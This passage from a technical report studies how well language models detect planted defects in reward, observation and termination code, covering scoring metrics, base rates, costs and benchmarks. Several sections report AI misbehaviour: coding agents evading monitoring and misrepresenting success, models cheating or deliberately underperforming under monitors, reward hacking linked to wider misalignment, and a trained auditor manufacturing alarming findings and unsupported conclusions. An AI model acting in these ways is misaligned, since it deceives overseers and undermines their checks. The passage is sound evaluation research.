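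Results for mutants of the same environment can be correlated too, because a model that misunderstands the environment may miss all of them. The 24 flawed models came from only eight clean ones. Results for clean files can be correlated for the same reason. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the held-out set pairs 337 buggy programs with 337 correct ones, but the correct ones include only 181 distinct solutions. A confidence interval computed by resampling whole environments, with all their mutants and clean copies, accounts for both kinds of correlation.

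Estimating a false alarm rate accurately requires many clean files. If a model raises no false alarms on 60 independent files, its true rate could still be nearly 5%.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and two ways to combine them

Write H for the detection rate, the share of planted defects that the model correctly reports, and F for the false alarm rate, the share of clean files on which it reports a defect. Youden's index combines them by subtraction:

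J = H − F.

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that ignores the code scores 0 on average, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half. In Mahmud's hardware benchmark, GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of faulty modules but rejected 59% of correct ones, so it scores only about 0.4.

The other common measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory. Suppose each file gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, and the reviewer flags it if the level passes a threshold. Suppose also that suspicion follows a normal distribution for clean files and another, with the same spread but a higher mean, for defective ones. Then d-prime is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

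d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(H) is the point below which a share H of a standard normal distribution lies. A more cautious reviewer uses a higher threshold, which lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged.

*Honesty Is a Race* gives figures for a worked example. Before any further training, its small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, called 62% of the buggy programs buggy and 71% of the correct ones correct. So H is 0.62, F is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, and

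J = 0.62 − 0.29 = 0.33, d′ = 0.31 + 0.55 = 0.86.

These values are for a three-billion-parameter model on short Python functions. They illustrate the arithmetic but do not show how current models perform on environment code.

The two measures can rank models differently. For example, model A might detect 80% of defects with 10% false alarms, while model B detects 60% with 2%.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Youden's index | d-prime |
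|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 2.12 |
| Model B | 60% | 2% | 0.58 | 2.31 |

Model A has the better Youden's index at its current threshold, but B separates defective from clean code better and has a stricter threshold for flagging. If the normal model holds, lowering B's threshold until its false-alarm rate matches A's 10% would raise its detection rate to about 85%. That assumption may be wrong for a given language model. The d′ value also becomes infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%, which a common correction avoids by adding 0.5 to each count of flagged files and 1 to each total.

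If the model gives a probability for each file, the experimenter can avoid the assumption by choosing a threshold that produces a fixed false alarm rate. METR did this for its monitors, and the best ones caught 80% to 90% of the bad behaviour at a 5% false alarm rate.

With one clean version per mutant, Youden's index equals the share of pairs in which the model flags only the mutant, minus the share in which it flags only the clean version. Pairs in which it flags both add equally to H and F, so they cancel out. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's experiment, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in 11%. In the remaining 7%, it flagged either neither version or only the clean one, so its index was between 0.04 and 0.11.

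### Precision depends on how common defects are

Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct. When each file produces at most one report, and every flag on a defective file names the right defect, it equals

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F),

where π is the base rate, the share of files that contain a defect. Neither H nor F involves π, so a benchmark can measure them with any mix of files, but its precision applies only to that mix. Here is what happens in 1,000 files with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

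| Base rate | Correct reports | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 75 | 73% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |

This model is eight times as likely to flag a defective file as a clean one, so a flag multiplies the odds of a defect by eight. At a base rate of 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, which is 89% precision. At a base rate of 5%, they go from 1:19 to 8:19, which is about 30%. To reach 89% precision at the 5% base rate with the same detection rate, the model could raise only about five false alarms in 950 clean files.

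Nobody seems to have measured the base rate of defects in reward, observation and termination code, and figures from related settings differ widely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Serious problems are rarer in agents' behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in about as many. An experimenter should therefore report precision at several base rates. The share of defects in a benchmark can't be used as the base rate, and METR gives the same warning about the labels in its transcripts.

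Hall and Thompson's study shows that even good detectors can raise many false alarms. They repeated METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the cheating and around 80% of the deliberate underperformance. OpenTools' news report based on this work, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A detector that caught 98% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 5% of clean transcripts would have that precision if about 3% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors look impractical where nearly every case must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

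### When is a flag worth raising?

A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, and a miss lets a defect into training. Call their costs C_F and C_M, and let q be the probability that a file has a defect. Flagging the file has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_F, and passing it has an expected cost of qC_M. Flagging is cheaper when

qC_M > (1 − q)C_F, which means q > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag every file with more than a 10% chance of a defect. Chow weighed errors in a similar way in 1970 to decide when a classifier should decline to answer.

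The cost rule needs a probability rather than a yes-or-no verdict. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for recognising reward hacking in transcripts, asks the model for the chance, from 0 to 100, that "the user would want you to flag this". The answer therefore depends partly on a guess about how the user weighs false alarms against misses. For the cost rule, the prompt should instead ask for the chance that the code violates its specification, and someone other than the model should set the costs of false alarms and misses.

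The probabilities also have to be accurate, and a language model's may not be. GPT-6 Astra gave a probability for each unexpected medical relationship it found in the clinical models. When Liu and Yang tested these relationships on later patients, the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Forecasts about patients are a different task from finding defects, but an experimenter should still check a model's probabilities on separate files and adjust them for the base rate where the model will be used.

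The loss assigned to each outcome also determines whether a model's verdicts are useful at all. Consider again the 1,000 files with a 5% base rate, an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The unit of loss here is one false alarm, and an engineer who checks a defective file is assumed to always find the defect.

| Cost of a miss | Check nothing | Check flagged files | Check every file |
|---|---|---|---|
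| 1 | 50 | 105 | 950 |
| 10 | 500 | 195 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,095 | 950 |

Checking the files the model flags and skipping the rest is the best choice only when a miss is between about 2.4 and 85.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The flags aren't worth reading if a miss is less serious than that, and if it is more serious, even the files the model passed need checking, because about 1.2% of them are defective.

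The expected cost per file is π(1 − H)C_M + (1 − π)FC_F. Ranking models by Youden's index, J, gives the same order as ranking them by expected cost only if πC_M = (1 − π)C_F. This requires a miss to cost the same as a false alarm when half the files are defective, and 19 times as much when 5% are. At a base rate of 5%, model B has a lower expected cost than model A whenever a miss costs less than 7.6 times as much as a false alarm, although B's index is lower.

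### What does a miss cost?

The best controlled evidence suggests that missing a defect does little harm, at least when the defect is weak tests and the model is small. Chuyifei Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. In one version, a solution earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds and 400 training steps.

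Zhang had registered the analysis in advance, with a difference of 1.5 percentage points as the largest that would count as negligible. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests did 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The result stayed within the margin in two other model families. This was not because the weak tests made only harmless mistakes. They accepted 2,821 solutions that the stronger tests rejected, and about 48% of these were verifiably wrong. (The rest reflected quirks of the tests or remained unresolved.)

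The wrong solutions looked like honest attempts, and the untrained model already made the same errors. The share of these errors did not grow during training, so the model apparently did not learn to seek them out. But the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, which would have misled a team that used it to judge progress, even though the model was hardly worse.

Other evidence suggests that some misses do much more harm. Zhang cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic errors in the reward for arithmetic problems caused anything from an early plateau to collapse. The pattern of the errors mattered more than their overall rate. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking in production training to wider misalignment, in that a model that learned to cheat on its tasks could also behave badly elsewhere. Zhang notes that this link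 depends on the model treating what it does as cheating, which the wrong Python solutions did not involve.

So the damage from a miss depends on the defect. A test that accepts some honest mistakes may do little damage, while a reward that an agent can collect by deleting the tests could do far more. Neither result measures the damage from a flipped sign or a stale observation in a simulated environment, which could range from none to a useless policy.

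In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer a way to estimate which flaws an agent will exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single opening bracket. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of these two rates the exposure of that kind of answer.

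The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. In the 12 runs where the model began to exploit a flaw, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. This was also the flaw that the judge accepted most often in six of those runs, but not in the other six. In four smaller runs, the model first exploited an answer that the judge accepted less often than the alternative, because it produced that answer 3.6 to 5.6 times as often. The model naturally produced these answers too rarely for exploitation to start, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them occasionally. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

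Severity weights for reward defects can follow the same logic. Suppose one defect wrongly gives the walker a bonus of 10 for entering cell 4, and another gives the same bonus for pushing against the wall at cell 0 ten times in a row. A walker that starts at cell 5 and moves at random enters cell 4 on its first step in half of its episodes. Once it is at the wall, there is about a one in a thousand chance that its next ten moves will all be pushes. The first defect should therefore get a much larger weight.

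The weighted detection rate is the total weight of the defects found divided by the total weight of all defects. It should accompany the unweighted rate because exposure depends on the agent and changes during training. In three of the four smaller runs just described, the other flaw later took over. Exposure also doesn't apply to defects that offer no undeserved reward, such as a stale observation. For these, the share of steps with wrong output is a reasonable starting point for the weight.

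### What happens when the score becomes a reward?

Developers can also use these scores to train reviewers, in which case scoring mistakes change the reviewer itself. *Honesty Is a Race* shows this with pairs of mutants and reference programs. The code model first learned the answer format, which also improved its accuracy, and was then trained by reinforcement learning. It received a fixed reward b for answering "correct", whether or not the program was correct, and a reward r for answering "buggy" with an input that exposed the bug. All other answers received no reward. Rewarding "correct" without checking it simulates bugs that a developer's tests would miss.

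When a program was buggy, the model always earned b for answering "correct". For answering "buggy", it earned pr on average, where p is the share of its counterexamples that worked. At the start of training p was 0.735, so "buggy" earned more on average if pr/b was above 1 at that value. Each row of the table gives one run's results after 100 training steps, or after 30 for the run without correct programs.

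| Training | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs passed | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 0.46 |
| pr/b = 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| pr/b = 2 | 74% | 79% | 0.53 |
| pr/b = 3 | 93% | 45% | 0.38 |
| pr/b = 1.25, buggy programs only | 100% | 0% | 0 |

When the reward for finding bugs was slightly too low, the model stopped looking for them. When the reward was too high, the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy, even though a false accusation could never earn a reward. It had learned to report bugs and applied this to programs that had none. Detection rate alone would give the reviewer in the last row a perfect score, even though it had become useless.

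Larger models have shown the same problem. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models, some with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. Rosu and Wang first scored each investigation separately, either by how alarming its findings were or by pass or fail on a target with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

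Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a method that was harder to exploit. They still needed targets with nothing planted to keep false positives low. When these made up half of each training batch, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality. These auditors questioned models instead of reading code, but code without planted defects is just as necessary for training code reviewers.

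### What to report

The table below is an example of a suitable report, with invented figures. The imaginary benchmark has 100 environments, each with two planted defects, one reference version and one harmless edit. The interval for planted defects assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the two defects in each environment.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Planted defects found, with an interval | 160 of 200: 80% (73% to 86%) |
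| Found by the model's first report alone | 150 of 200: 75% |
| Hits with the right consequence | 120 of 160: 75% |
| Found among defects that simple scripts miss | 70 of 100: 70% |
| Detection rate for each defect type | Flipped sign 95%, stale observation 60%, and so on |
| False alarms on reference versions | 10 of 100: 10% (6% to 17%) |
| False alarms on harmless edits | 18 of 100: 18% (12% to 27%) |
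| Youden's index and d-prime, from reference versions | 0.70 and 2.12 |
| Precision at several base rates | 89% at 50%, 73% at 25%, 30% at 5%, 14% at 2% |
| Cost per 1,000 files at a 5% base rate | 105, 195 or 1,095 false alarms if a miss costs 1, 10 or 100 |
| Real defects that nobody planted | 3 confirmed, all corrected before the final run |
| Refusals and unreadable replies | 2 on defective files, 1 on a clean file |

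The precision figures need intervals as well. At a base rate of 5%, uncertainty in the false alarm rate alone means precision could be from 19% to 43%, and narrowing that range requires more clean files, not more planted defects. The experimenter should also publish the model's reply and the verdict for every file, so that readers can apply their own matching rules, base rates, and weights for misses and false alarms.

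## Which planted defects do models find, and which do they miss?

No published study seems to have planted defects in reward, observation or termination code and asked language models to find them. Gou and Lu planted these kinds of defect, but used them to test automatic checks. Other researchers have tested language models on defects in machine learning code, games and tables of data. Their results don't include a detection rate for environment code, but they give some idea of what makes a defect hard for a model to find.

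In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), language models checked websites that a language model had generated for training web agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the unchecked websites could be completed within a limited number of steps, and a single round of checking still left many defects that blocked a task. These defects were accidental and made tasks impossible, whereas an agent can usually carry on despite a flipped sign or a stale observation.

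### Repairing planted defects in machine learning code

The largest test of planted defects is *BuggyMLE*, published in November 2026. It starts from 22 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. For each competition, it builds a working repository that loads the data, trains a model and writes the model's predictions to a file.

A language model agent called the injector then explored each repository and made harmful edits wherever they seemed to fit, without a fixed list of defect types. A script accepted the edits only if they were extensive enough and the program either crashed or scored worse by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. Where the team had not measured that variation, a drop of at least 10% was enough.

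Some of the accepted edits were still harmless, so another agent, the oracle, separated them from the harmful ones in two passes. It first undid the edits in order of their likely importance until the original score returned. This pass can't classify every edit correctly, because the oracle may undo a harmless edit along the way and stop before it reaches a harmful one with a small effect. The oracle then applied each edit alone to the clean repository and measured the change in score. Of the 364 edits in the first version of the benchmark, 97 (27%) had no material effect on the test score, and the team removed nearly all of them from the final tasks.

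*BuggyMLE* measures how well models repair defects that damage the final result, because its oracle judged edits only by the score. The oracle would have discarded both the walker's stale observation and its mislabelled time limit as harmless.

To vary the difficulty, the team removed defects one at a time and saved a copy of each repository when ten, five and one remained. For the hardest level, it doubled the size of the repositories and planted 23 to 60 defects in each. Each level has 22 tasks.

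The model under test received the faulty repository, a description of the competition and the score the clean version should reach. It could run commands and edit any file, but it did not see the clean code or a list of defects. Every repository was faulty, so the benchmark cannot measure a false alarm rate. A model is not penalized for rewriting correct code that it suspects is faulty, as long as the program still works.

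The expected score is also a strong hint. In one task with ten defects, a model repaired seven at once and reached an error of 0.4289. The expected error was 0.4156, so the model concluded that defects remained and found the other three. The equivalent hint for the walker would be that a trained agent should earn 5, which would expose the flipped step cost and the impossible goal but not the other two mutants.

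A task counted as fully repaired if the score reached at least 99% of the clean score, the program still used the files that had contained defects, and a language model judge confirmed that every defect was really fixed. The team tested ten existing models and four versions of a small model it had trained. The table gives the share of tasks fully repaired, with the share of individual defects fixed in brackets, for six of the existing models.

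| Model | 1 defect | 5 defects | 10 defects | 23–60 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% (95.5%) | 31.8% (82.7%) | 13.6% (80.9%) | 9.1% (54.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% (90.9%) | 27.3% (77.3%) | 31.8% (84.1%) | 0% (86.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% (77.3%) | 18.2% (75.5%) | 0% (73.2%) | 0% (54.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (63.6%) | 4.5% (47.3%) | 0% (38.6%) | 0% (49.0%) |
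| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% (27.3%) | 13.6% (33.6%) | 13.6% (22.3%) | 4.5% (33.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% (18.2%) | 0% (29.1%) | 0% (15.0%) | 0% (14.0%) |

With 22 tasks per level and one attempt at each, each task accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The 95.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 is 21 of 22 tasks, with a 95% interval from about 77% to almost 100%. At ten defects, it trails Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only four tasks.

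The full-repair rate falls steeply as defects are added, mostly because a full repair requires fixing every defect. If a model fixes each defect with probability p, independently of the others, it fixes all n with probability pⁿ. For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives 0.827⁵ = 39% with five defects and 0.809¹⁰ = 12% with ten, close to the observed 31.8% and 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86% of the defects at the hardest level but completed no task. The share of defects fixed is therefore a better guide to a model's ability, and it falls much more slowly than the full-repair rate.

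### Why can the score recover while defects remain?

With ten defects, Claude Opus 5.5 brought the score back to the clean level in 64% of tasks but fully repaired only 13.6%. This is partly because a few defects can cause most of the drop in score, so a model that fixes those can gain little by finding the rest. Strong models also make up for missed defects by improving something else. In 10 of the 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's final program ranked higher in the competition than the clean repository did.

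The same gap appeared when the team ran other models on a separate collection of 190 repositories, each with about ten planted edits. Claude Opus 5 restored the clean score in 69% of runs, but a reviewing model confirmed that it had dealt with the harmful edits in only 53%. Anyone looking only at the scores would have overestimated how many defects the models found.

For an environment, the problem is worse if the score comes from the faulty reward itself. A walker trained with the flipped step cost earns 60, twelve times the expected 5, so the unrepaired code would pass a repair test that requires 99% of the clean score. A repair benchmark for reward code therefore has to measure performance with the reference version and check separately that the defect is gone.

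### Which machine learning defects were hardest to fix?

Whether models fixed a defect depended most on whether it showed up in the score they could see. While it works, a model can compute a validation score on data with known answers, but its final grade comes from test data whose answers it never sees. The team called a defect visible if it lowered the validation score and silent if it damaged only the test predictions. One silent defect, an off-by-one error in the labels, left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017. All ten models examined at this level of detail fixed silent defects substantially less often than visible ones.

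In one task with a single silent defect, the injector had added random noise to the test predictions in the file that writes them out. The small model Qwen3.5-9B saw a validation score of 0.804 instead of the expected 0.809, mistook this trivial gap for the defect, and adjusted settings for 43 turns without opening the faulty file. After training on planted defects in other repositories, the same model read the output code and removed the noise by its sixth turn.

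Defects in the code that formats and writes the predictions were the hardest for most models:

| Model | Output defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on planted defects | 83% |

This may partly be the same difficulty, since code that runs after validation can't lower the validation score. The last row suggests that the weakness reflects habit as much as ability. A nine-billion-parameter model learned to check places it had not checked before, and it fixed 80.9% of the defects in repositories with ten defects, the same share as Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest models fixed similar shares of defects in repositories for image, signal, tabular and text data.

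Models also fixed realistic defects less often. Claude Opus 5 rated each defect's realism from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (a mistake a competent engineer could easily make). A human practitioner who rated 30 of the defects without seeing these scores placed 27 in the same band. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the defects rated 4 or 5 and 27–28% of the others, by a strict count of the planted lines left at the end. The difference persisted within repositories that contained both kinds. With ten defects planted, Sonnet 5 removed 12 of 93 realistic defects and 29 of 104 less realistic ones.

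There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The rater was a language model, and it may have given low marks to defects that language models easily recognise as wrong, so the rating may partly measure detectability. Also, many of the realistic defects were poor choices rather than errors of logic, such as throwing away too many negative examples before training. Nothing in the code contradicts such a choice, just as nothing in the walker's code contradicts a step cost of −2.

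One of the defects rated 5 more closely resembles an environment error. Like the stale observation and the AntMaze reward, it consists of a correct line in the wrong place. The code has to switch the neural network into training mode at the start of every pass through the data, but the injector moved this switch to just before the loop over passes. The network left training mode after the first pass and never returned, so some of its internal statistics stayed frozen for 44 of 45 passes.

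Many of the injected edits also included a comment justifying them. These comments could mislead a model or give the defect away, and the published rates do not separate the two effects.

### Finding bugs by playing a game

Games are closer to reinforcement learning environments because they also keep a state, accept actions and return observations. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether language models could find bugs in 30 small games by playing them. A model sent commands to each game, compared the response with what it expected, tried to reproduce anything suspicious and wrote a report. In one condition the model could only play the game, while in the other it could also consult the design documents and source code.

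A team of agents wrote each game in the benchmark, and another agent tested it. If the tester found too few bugs, the system added features to make the game more complicated and tried again. Three professional testers then examined 378 suspected bugs and accepted 124, which became the benchmark's bugs. Jiang and colleagues describe these bugs as injected, but the procedure was looser than planting known errors.

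The answer key contains only bugs that an agent had already reported. Bugs that this agent overlooked don't count as misses for anyone else, so the models may have found a smaller share of the bugs than the published figures show. The games also have no bug-free reference versions.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, found 60 of the 124 bugs, or 48.4%. The table shows how much this depended on the number of steps and access to the code.

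| Steps allowed | Playing only | With documents and code |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 23.4% | 34.7% |
| 200 | 29.0% | 41.1% |
| 500 | 35.5% | 48.4% |

These models are no longer the strongest available. On the *BuggyMLE* tasks with one defect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) made a full repair 27.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) did so 90.9% of the time. Current models would probably find more of the game bugs too.

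Jiang and colleagues also sorted the bugs by how hard they are to detect. An easy bug is apparent from a single observation, a medium one from a short sequence of actions, and a hard one only from events that lie far apart. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the code, it found about 30% of the medium bugs after 500 steps. Within 300 steps, it had found most of the easy bugs it would ever find. The detection rate for hard bugs depended most on the number of steps and was still rising at the end.

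Three bugs in a text adventure called *Castle* have close counterparts in environment code.

| Bug in the game | Counterpart in an environment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three key fragments are enough to make the key | The condition for success is too loose | Easy |
| The room description mentions a key inside a closed drawer | The observation leaks hidden information | Easy |
| A dropped object is missing from the room description | The observation does not follow the state | Medium |

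In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.6 played this game with access to the code and a memory of its earlier sessions. It found both observation bugs in its first session of up to 300 steps and the key bug in the second. This trial is the closest to a direct test of observation defects, but it covers only three bugs in one game. The difficulty labels are also not entirely reliable, because the bug list labels the leaked key easy while the instructions for the human testers use it as an example of a medium bug.

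Jiang and colleagues score only the share of known bugs found, so wrong reports don't lower a model's score. They argue that a missed bug may reach users, while people can quickly discard a false report. But 254 of the original testing agent's candidates, two thirds of what it reported, were rejected because they were not bugs, which suggests that reviewing false reports could take considerable work.

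### Planted faults with clean controls

The best evidence on types of defect that also includes clean samples comes from data rather than code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) made 280 extracts of 120 rows from four tables of physical measurements, each with a card giving the meaning and unit of every column. Half of the extracts were clean. Each of the others had one of seven faults, with 20 extracts per fault: mixed units, negated values, duplicated rows, a shuffled target column, swapped columns, a placeholder of −999 for missing values, or rounding.

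GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, read each extract four times, and Dong counted an extract as flagged if the model said to block it in any of the four readings. The model flagged 65 of the 140 faulty extracts (46%) and 4 of the 140 clean ones (3%). It flagged none of the 20 extracts with a shuffled target and none of the 20 with duplicated rows, but 65 of the 100 with other faults. With no detections in 20 extracts, the true rate for either missed fault could be as high as 14%. A reader has to compare many rows with one another to notice a duplicate, and the model did not do this while reading.

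A script that Dong wrote from the cards flagged 92 faulty extracts and no clean ones. The model caught 20 faulty extracts that the script missed, and in 18 of them it correctly identified the fault as mixed units or swapped columns. One of its explanations was that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have a mean radius of 1.6 picometres. The script was better at everything that Dong could write down as a rule, but the model was useful when finding the fault meant relating the meanings of several columns.

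In another experiment, Dong falsified the output of correct scientific programs, in some cases consistently across the log, the results file and the report. An automatic check that these three agreed caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 consistent falsifications. The model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out from the code what the result should have been, and its reasoning about the fault was sound in 21. Like the consistency check, Gou and Lu's step ledger misses this kind of error when the reward line has the wrong sign. A model that reads the code and calculates the reward for one step could catch it, at least when the program is short.

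Dong's third result concerns what models miss in ordinary code. The sample was 110 short Python programs, written by a language model, that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Three models read the programs and left 57 unflagged. Two model raters, one of which had also run the experiments, judged that for 44 of these 57, the written description did not specify the behavior the hidden tests checked. Many apparent misses may therefore be gaps in the specification, which is another reason to write the specification before planting any defects.

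### Comparing reward, observation and termination defects

Gou and Lu's results for individual faults show which environment defects a learning curve can reveal. The figures below are for the pendulum task, with each fault present at every opportunity and three training runs per fault.

| Fault | Runs caught by the gain threshold | Runs caught by the seed spread |
|---|---|---|
| Observation replaced by zeros | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
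| Observation one step old | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reward replaced by zero | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward one step old | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Time limit never reported | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Time limit reported as termination | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each part of the environment has crude faults that show up in the curve and subtle ones that mostly don't. Reward defects as a whole should therefore not be ranked above or below observation defects, because how a defect shows up matters more than where it is. If reviewing models rely on the scores they can see, as they seem to have done in *BuggyMLE*, they should have the most trouble with the subtle faults in this table. This is an inference, because Gou and Lu's experiment didn't involve language models.

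The next table compares the closest measurements with an estimate for a model that reads both the code and a written specification. Every entry in the last column is inferred.

| Defect | What gives it away | Nearest measurement | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | One line that conflicts with the goal | A small model flagged 62% of one-change mutants and 29% of correct programs (*Honesty Is a Race*) | Low |
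| Wrong scale | A number that differs from the specification | Models fixed realistic but poor choices least often (*BuggyMLE*) | Low if the number is specified, otherwise high |
| Stale observation | The order of two lines, or two successive steps | About 30% of medium game bugs found (Jiang and colleagues) | Medium |
| Swapped fields | Values that don't fit their meaning | A model found some swapped columns that a script missed (Dong) | Medium |
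| Impossible goal | Two lines that contradict each other, or any long run | Models fixed visible defects more often than silent ones (*BuggyMLE*) | Low with a run, medium without |
| Mislabelled time limit | The meaning of the end signals and the learning algorithm | None for language models | Uncertain |

A flipped sign should be the easiest defect to find by reading. If the specification asks the walker to reach cell 10 in as few steps as possible, a reward line that starts with +1 directly contradicts it. Flipped signs are harder to spot in larger environments, where a reward may subtract a cost that another file has already made negative, and the reader has to follow the number through both files to know which sign is right. Similarly, Deshpande and colleagues found that, in transcripts of cheating, models struggled more to detect cheating that depended on meaning than cheating apparent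 from the form of the code.

Missing code is probably harder to notice than wrong code, because no remaining line looks suspicious. The *BuggyMLE* count of surviving lines leaves out defects made only by deleting code, so it can't confirm this.

A model can find a stale observation by reading the code, or by taking a step and comparing the observation with the new state. In the walker, a careful reader can see that `step()` reads the position before changing it, because the two lines are close together. In a robot simulation, the state may change inside a call to the physics engine, so the reader has to know what that call does. A log of the episode makes the comparison possible but doesn't guarantee that a model will make it, as Dong's duplicated rows suggest. Writing a short script to make the comparison would be more reliable than reading down a column of numbers.

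Whether models will find the mislabelled time limit is the hardest to predict. The faulty line contradicts no other line in the file, so a reviewer has to know how learning algorithms use the two end signals. The strongest models very likely know this, since Gymnasium's documentation explains it, but a lot of older code merges the signals, so the faulty line looks normal. If the specification states whether the limit is part of the task, the defect could be easy to find for a model that checks each signal against its definition. Otherwise, even an expert could only say that the answer depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

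## Does success on planted defects carry over to real ones?

All of these rates are for planted defects. They are useful only if a model that finds planted defects also finds accidental ones, and no published study seems to have tested this for environment code. Software engineers have tested a similar assumption about mutants and test suites, and several teams have had language models look for faults in benchmarks without planted defects.

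### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from the histories of five Java programs. They started from 1,179 bug-fixing changes and dropped any fault they could not reproduce with a test or separate from unrelated edits. For each remaining fault, they prepared test suites that differed only by the test that exposed it. They then ran the suites on mutants of the repaired program to see whether that test also killed mutants the other tests had missed.

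Success on planted defects carried over for 73% of the real faults. Test suites that detected more planted defects (mutants) also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers allowed for how much of the program each suite ran. The other 95 faults had no matching mutant. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), 25 of these would need a stronger version of an existing mutation operator, as swapped arguments do, and 7 would need a new operator. The remaining 63, more than a sixth of all the faults, are beyond simple mutation. For example, no small generic edit imitates a fault that programmers could repair only by changing the algorithm.

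A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard. Gay and Salahirad took 144 faults from the same collection and mutated only the lines that programmers had changed to repair them. They called a mutant strongly coupled to a fault if it made exactly the same tests fail as the fault did, for the same reasons. About half of the faults had at least one such mutant, but only 10% of the 32,002 mutants qualified. The share of real faults with such a mutant is probably lower in general, because the study left out faults whose changed lines produced no mutants.

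Simple mutants can imitate many real faults, but most mutants made on the same lines as a real fault don't imitate it. An average over every mutant a tool can generate would therefore mainly reflect errors unlike the real ones. This supports choosing operators from known faults in the field, as the catalogue for environment code does. Some of the real boundary faults that Gou and Lu list, such as a log that gave one agent's return instead of the sum for several agents, would need their own operators.

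These studies measured how well tests, rather than readers of the code, detect defects. Gay and Salahirad note that mutants tend to be one-line changes, while real faults often affect several lines. That difference could greatly affect how well a model reviewing the code detects them.

It isn't clear whether planted defects are easier or harder to find than real ones. The realism ratings in *BuggyMLE* suggest that they are easier, since a model removed fewer of the realistic defects. But Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real ones. A person or model that tries to write a subtle defect may make it harder to find than a real one.

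### Estimating how many real defects exist

The 1970s method of estimating real bugs from planted ones is called error seeding and usually carries Harlan Mills's name. Its formula is

real defects in total ≈ real defects found ÷ share of planted defects found.

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 defects in an environment library, and a reviewing model finds 16 of them (80%) along with 8 real defects. The estimated total is then 8 / 0.8 = 10 real defects, of which 2 remain undiscovered.

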